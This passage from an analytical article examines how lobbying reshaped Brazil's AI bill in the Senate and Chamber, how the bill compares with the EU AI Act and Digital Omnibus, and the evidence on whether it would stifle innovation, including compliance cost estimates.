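Industry-friendly senators did not get everything they wanted on the list of risky uses. Gomes kept it open to additions by regulators, arguing that a closed list would unfairly favour companies whose risky uses were not on it. He accepted part of an amendment by Mecias de Jesus that strengthens regulators' duty to justify additions. As under the July draft, regulators must also allow public participation and analyse the likely impact before adding a use.

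The European Commission can add uses to the EU list only within the areas already named there, such as employment or policing, and only if they are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Brazil's regulators could in principle add an entirely new area.

### Workers

Under the July draft, regulators and the labour ministry were to write guidelines and rules with eight aims, and the whole private sector was expected to comply. The aims included curbing mass dismissals caused by AI, especially those without collective bargaining, and guaranteeing human supervision of automated decisions to punish or fire workers. The November draft kept only the guidelines, with three milder aims: reducing harm to workers, increasing benefits and valuing collective agreements. In December Gomes added a fourth aim, on training, from an amendment by Fabiano Contarato.

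Izalci Lucas proposed deleting the employment entry from the high-risk list, along with the aims on collective bargaining and mass dismissals. Gomes listed this amendment as rejected, but the same draft dropped the aim on mass dismissals and softened the one on bargaining. Gomes wrote that the text already matched international instruments without limiting "new forms of production and technology". This suggests that Lucas got part of what he wanted, but Gomes did not attribute the change to the amendment, and the public record does not tie it to a particular business group.

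Mecias de Jesus helped remove social media from the high-risk list but also proposed safety rules for platform workers and human review of algorithmic decisions affecting workers' rights, so party or industry loyalty does not explain every position. Gomes rejected those proposals. Data Privacy Brasil called the result a setback and pointed out that Brazil's constitution provides for protecting workers from automation. It still supported the November draft as a balance between innovation and rights.

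### Exemptions and paperwork

In July the bill exempted testing, development and research only if their purpose remained exclusively scientific investigation and development. Gomes refused to widen this exemption, saying the law's broad scope was necessary to protect rights. In November he partly accepted amendments by Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, and exempted research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions.

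The November draft also exempts services that only store or transport data for AI systems, which helps data centres and telecoms companies. Gomes did not list this exemption among his main changes or attribute it to an amendment. The draft also lets regulators offer simpler rules to more kinds of projects, including public-private partnerships and work that serves industrial policy.

Gomes attributed his decision to make the preliminary risk assessment optional to an amendment by Mara Gabrilli that was mostly about health care. But according to his own summary, Gabrilli had asked for a faster way to accept assessments by foreign authorities, a much smaller change. In the same document, he rejected an amendment to delete the assessment, citing the assessment's "importance".

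Gomes also changed his mind about public participation in algorithmic impact assessments. In July he defended it, writing that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny, and rejected amendments by Pontes, Oliveira and Rogério. The July draft made participation part of the assessment, depending on the risk and the company's size. The November draft lets regulators decide when it is necessary. On 5 December he recorded several of the amendments he had rejected in July as partly accepted, because they removed "excessive requirements".

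Gomes rejected some business requests, including seats in the SIA for employers' confederations and free-trade zones for AI data centres. The copyright chapter also stayed in the bill, although strict liability for high-risk systems had already been removed.

### Did the changes make the bill less European?

Several of Gomes's changes in the November draft brought the bill closer to the EU AI Act, although he claimed the draft moved away from Europe's approach and cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness in support. The new research exemption closely follows Article 2(8) of the Act, including the exception for tests in real conditions. The draft also added the EU's exception for a "narrow procedural task".

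| Provision | Before | After | Compared with the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media recommendation | High risk under conditions (July) | Not listed (December) | Closer |
| Credit scoring | High risk (original bill) | Not listed (June) | Further away |
| Allocating tasks to workers | High risk (July) | Not mentioned (November) | Further away |
| Scale of use as a criterion for new high-risk uses | Included (July) | Removed (November) | Further away |
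| Preliminary assessment | Required for all systems (July) | Optional for most (November) | Closer |
| Research before release | Exempt if purely scientific (July) | Exempt, except real-world tests (November) | Closer, with similar wording |
| Generative AI risk duty in Article 31 | All commercial developers (July) | Deleted (December) | Closer |
| Aims for protecting workers | Eight (July) | Four (December) | Closer, as the Act has no such list |

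Some of the deleted provisions resembled ones the EU had considered and dropped. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to treat the recommendation systems of the largest social networks as high risk. The final Act left them out, but the EU regulates them under the Digital Services Act. Brazil had no equivalent law when the Senate voted, so removing these systems from the bill left a larger gap than it did in Europe.

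The July draft's duties for general-purpose AI also came largely from the Parliament's 2023 position. They follow its article on "foundation models" almost clause by clause, including its requirement for appropriate "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility". In November Gomes dropped that requirement and limited most of the duties to systems with systemic risk, a distinction the final EU Act also makes. He kept the duty to reduce energy use, which also comes from the Parliament's text.

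Lobbying weakened the bill but did not always make it less like the EU AI Act. The clearest departures were on credit and work, where Brazil removed protections that the EU kept.

### What has happened in the Chamber?

Lobbying continued after the bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* reports that an OpenAI lobbyist visited the deputy Adriana Ventura in July 2025, on the same day she asked the Chamber's AI committee to invite a list of experts. One of those experts, Juliano Maranhão of the Lawgorithm Institute, testified on 2 September. He questioned whether training AI on protected works violates copyright and argued for lower development costs, positions that Aos Fatos considers aligned with big technology companies' interests. The timing of the visit does not show that OpenAI suggested Maranhão.

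The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, has called for flexible rules and a "living law". The Senate text is already flexible in some ways: its high-risk list is open, and one article requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating. If Ribeiro gives regulators more room to set the rules, the bill will move further from the EU Act's detailed approach. If he cuts duties from the bill, the effect on its resemblance to the EU Act will depend on which ones he cuts, as it did in the Senate.

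## Would the bill stifle innovation?

The bill is not yet law, so nobody has measured its effect on innovation. Both sides argue from predictions, counts of the duties it would impose, and Europe's experience with the AI Act. That experience is useful where the bill resembles the Act, mainly in its treatment of high-risk systems, but is much less useful for judging features that only Brazil's bill has, such as payment for training data.

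### The case against the bill

The most common complaint is that compliance would cost small companies the most. ABIACOM, a trade association for AI and online commerce, warned Congress of "severe barriers" in an open letter, according to E-Commerce Update's *Artificial Intelligence regulation project should harm SMEs and startups, according to ABIACOM*. Think Tank ABES's *Os cinco pontos de atenção que devem ser considerados na prática*, from a software industry association, accepts that governance rules can benefit small businesses but objects to imposing them without adjusting for company size. An impact assessment takes about as much work for a product with a hundred customers as for one with a million. ABES also feared that explaining a system could expose what makes a small company's product distinctive, though the Senate text lets companies withhold trade secrets.

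In *Marco da IA pode travar startups e afastar investimentos no Brasil* (Jornal Empresas & Negócios, 2026), a lawyer who runs a consultancy makes the broadest attack on the bill. She argues that bad regulation is worse than none, because companies pay for compliance without the predictability that would justify the cost. In her view, Brazil is importing Europe's model without Europe's institutions. She also compares the maximum fine of R$50 million with what start-ups raise. This comparison is probably misleading, because if the limit works as it does in Brazil's data protection law, a start-up with R$5 million in revenue could be fined at most R$100,000 per infraction.

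Another objection is that the bill covers harmless uses. ITS Rio's *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) counts up to 14 duties that would apply to a 3D camera for estimating the weight of cattle.

The copyright chapter could also push model development abroad. Copyright law generally covers acts within a country's borders, so a company might train its model elsewhere, pay Brazilian authors nothing, and sell the finished product in Brazil. The cost of paying authors would then fall mainly on developers who train in Brazil.

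Only some of these objections depend on the bill's resemblance to the EU AI Act. The paperwork for high-risk systems and the need for well-staffed regulators come largely from the European model. But the EU Act has no equivalent to the bill's general set of rights against low-risk systems or its requirement of payment for training data, so removing those provisions, as some critics want, would make the bill more like the EU Act.

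### The case for the bill

The bill's supporters reply that its duties grow with risk. CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society representatives that helps steer Brazil's internet policy, took this view in a technical note on the Senate text. It says that systems that are not high-risk, generative or general-purpose need only tell people they are dealing with AI, protect their data and avoid discrimination. Other Brazilian laws already cover much of this. *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide by FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, also says that low-risk systems would have light duties. It accepts limiting human review to high-risk systems, because reviewing every automated decision could be expensive.

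These descriptions are consistent with ITS Rio's count of 14 duties, because ITS Rio counts each right separately. The number of duties is also a poor measure of the work involved. For example, a camera that weighs cattle makes no decisions about people, so complying with a duty not to discriminate would take its maker almost no work.

The lighter rules for small companies are less solid than supporters suggest. CGI.br cites three articles:

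- Article 7 has regulators set special deadlines and simpler procedures for explanations, according to company size.
- Article 67 has them set different criteria for systems from small businesses and start-ups that help develop the national technology industry.
- Article 73 provides for simplified regimes for some research and public-interest projects.

All three leave the details to regulators, so a founder reading the bill today could not tell how much work these articles would save. The exemption for research before release is more certain because it is written into the bill itself. Sandboxes would help only the companies admitted to them.

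Supporters also promise legal certainty. In *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), a professor told the Chamber that clear and proportionate rules make things more predictable for innovators. Even without the bill, companies have to follow data protection and consumer law, and Startupi notes that they also faced strict new demands from the electoral court in 2026. But a general AI law makes things predictable only if companies can tell which duties apply to them. CGI.br therefore wants to make the preliminary risk assessment compulsory again, in a short form with simpler versions for small businesses. This would add a duty but could reduce uncertainty.

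### Is Pix a fair comparison?

Bioni and colleagues argue that Pix, the instant payment system Brazil's Central Bank launched in November 2020, proves that regulation and innovation can go together. They say Pix developed under strong regulation and through close work between the Central Bank and financial institutions, and that the bill takes the same approach by sharing rule-making with industry and creating regulatory sandboxes.

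Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, was a great success, but it is poor evidence that the AI bill would help innovation. The Central Bank designed and runs Pix, and required the larger banks to offer it. The AI bill would not create any product or guarantee one a market. Pix shows that a capable regulator can build good public infrastructure, but it doesn't show that documentation and impact assessments help private developers.

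Brazil's 2013 law on payment institutions is a closer parallel. It let companies that were not banks offer payment accounts under Central Bank supervision, and firms such as Nubank grew under those rules. The law helped private innovators mainly by opening a market that had been hard to enter. The AI bill could do less to help in this way, because companies can already sell most AI products in Brazil without special permission.

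The comparison is also awkward for the bill's supporters, because an AI service built by a public body, as Pix was, could face more rules than a private competitor. By ITS Rio's count, the Senate text puts up to 14 extra duties on the public sector.

### What would compliance cost?

ITS Rio has tried to measure the bill's burden on actual projects in Brazil by counting duties rather than costs. It examined the 37 immediate-impact actions in the federal government's AI plan and judged 20 of them likely to be high-risk. Fourteen of those would face up to 59 duties, and the other six, which use generative AI, up to 68. One of the 20 is a system to identify students at risk of dropping out, with a budget of R$500,000 a year. ITS Rio says the plan sets aside no money for compliance. The study lists no funder.

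These figures are upper limits, because they combine the duties of developers, distributors and deployers, and because ITS Rio chose the stricter classification where it was unsure. Some of its choices are debatable. For example, it treats software that checks the quality of food bought for school meals as high-risk, though no item on the bill's list clearly covers it. The 37 actions are also a poor sample of Brazilian innovation, since 33 are aimed at the public sector. The study is better evidence that the government has under-budgeted its own plan than that start-ups would fail under the bill.

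The EU has monetary estimates of compliance costs. A 2021 study by the research groups CEPS, ICF and Wavestone, funded by the European Commission, estimated that the high-risk requirements would cost €29,277 for a hypothetical system worth €170,000, or about 17% of its value. Setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost a further €193,000 to €330,000. The Commission's proposal that year used lower figures of €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems.

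The cost of compliance depends heavily on how many of the required steps a company already takes. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the 2021 study to predict that the EU's act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that the 17% figure was a maximum, for high-risk systems at companies that had taken none of the steps before. All these figures come from models rather than companies' accounts, because the EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet.

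The number of companies affected is also uncertain. The Jornal Empresas & Negócios article repeats a claim that a third of European start-ups expect to count as high-risk. That figure comes from a 2022 survey of 113 AI start-ups by appliedAI, a Munich organisation with corporate partners. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of systems to qualify. Half the start-ups surveyed thought the Act would slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. These were expectations about a draft law, from companies with a reason to complain. When appliedAI later classified 106 business systems itself, it found that 18% were high-risk. It could not settle the status of another 40%, and that uncertainty may cost a small company as much as compliance would.

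I would not convert any of these sums into reais.

Most of the cost is staff time, which is cheaper in Brazil, but Brazilian start-ups tend to have less revenue to pay for it. The European figures also leave out the payments to authors and the impact assessments by private companies that the bill would require.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law?

In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Relative to the US, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18%, and the average amount raised per deal by about 40%. The paper covered only the first few months, when investors may simply have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

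Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. This is stronger evidence that a broad digital law can drive out small developers.

The GDPR's effects are an imperfect guide to the AI bill's, however, because the GDPR covers almost any business that handles personal data, whereas the bill's heaviest duties apply to a list of sensitive uses. The effect of Brazil's own data protection law is also hard to judge. Brazilian start-ups raised record sums in 2021, the law's first full year in force, but interest rates were low around the world that year.

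### Europe's second thoughts

The best-known source for critics of EU regulation is a September 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote at the European Commission's request. He argued that overlapping and restrictive rules, including the GDPR and the AI Act, hold back technology companies. He also blamed fragmented markets and a shortage of capital, and did not isolate the AI Act's effect. A year later he called for a pause in the act's rules for high-risk systems.

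Both sides in Brazil have used the report. Gomes cited it when he made the bill less strict, and Bioni and colleagues cite it to argue that Brazil has avoided Europe's rigid approach. However, the bill also imposes duties on high-risk systems before release.

The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The omnibus was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

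| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance "heavier than expected", according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it has since updated.

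The Omnibus also softens some duties. It extends relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, narrows the definition of a safety component, and requires companies only to support their staff in learning about AI, not to ensure that they understand it. Machinery moves to its own safety law, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). But the risk tiers remain, and the list of bans has grown. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. Brazil's Senate text would also ban systems for making child sexual abuse material, and CGI.br wants the Chamber to add the deepfake ban.

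Critics can fairly say that Brazil is copying a timetable problem that Europe has just had to fix. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the EU's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only delay the problem, because the demands on high-risk systems are still excessive. If this is right, the same criticism applies to much of Brazil's high-risk chapter.

The delay supports the narrower conclusion that duties cost companies more when they start before companies know how to meet them. Brazil's bill leaves even more of the detail to regulators than the EU Act does, but the Chamber could reduce the risk of higher costs by starting the high-risk duties only after regulators have published their rules. Waiting for European results would take much longer, since the EU's high-risk duties will not fully apply until August 2028.

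### Is Goiás an alternative?

Some critics prefer the approach of Goiás, a state in central Brazil that passed its own AI law in May 2025. The law mainly promotes the industry. According to Bioni and colleagues, it focuses on the rights of developers and operators and devotes two chapters to attracting data centres, apparently in part through simpler environmental rules.

They object that it does little for the people AI systems affect and does not clearly reserve computing capacity for Brazilian companies or universities. A unit under the state's government secretariat would enforce it, and they consider that unit vulnerable to political interference. They compare the strategy to Texas's use of deregulation to attract Silicon Valley companies, and warn that Brazil would export data and natural resources while importing unsuitable systems.

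Two of these three critics worked on the federal bill. Their warning about dependence is a prediction, but their point about enforcement is more concrete, because a body inside a government is badly placed to police that government's use of AI.

The Goiás AI law also cannot replace most of the federal bill. Brazil's constitution reserves civil law and data protection to the federal level, so a state cannot write its own rules on liability or copyright. Congress could adopt the Goiás law's support for industry, but it would still have to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm and whether developers owe authors for training data.
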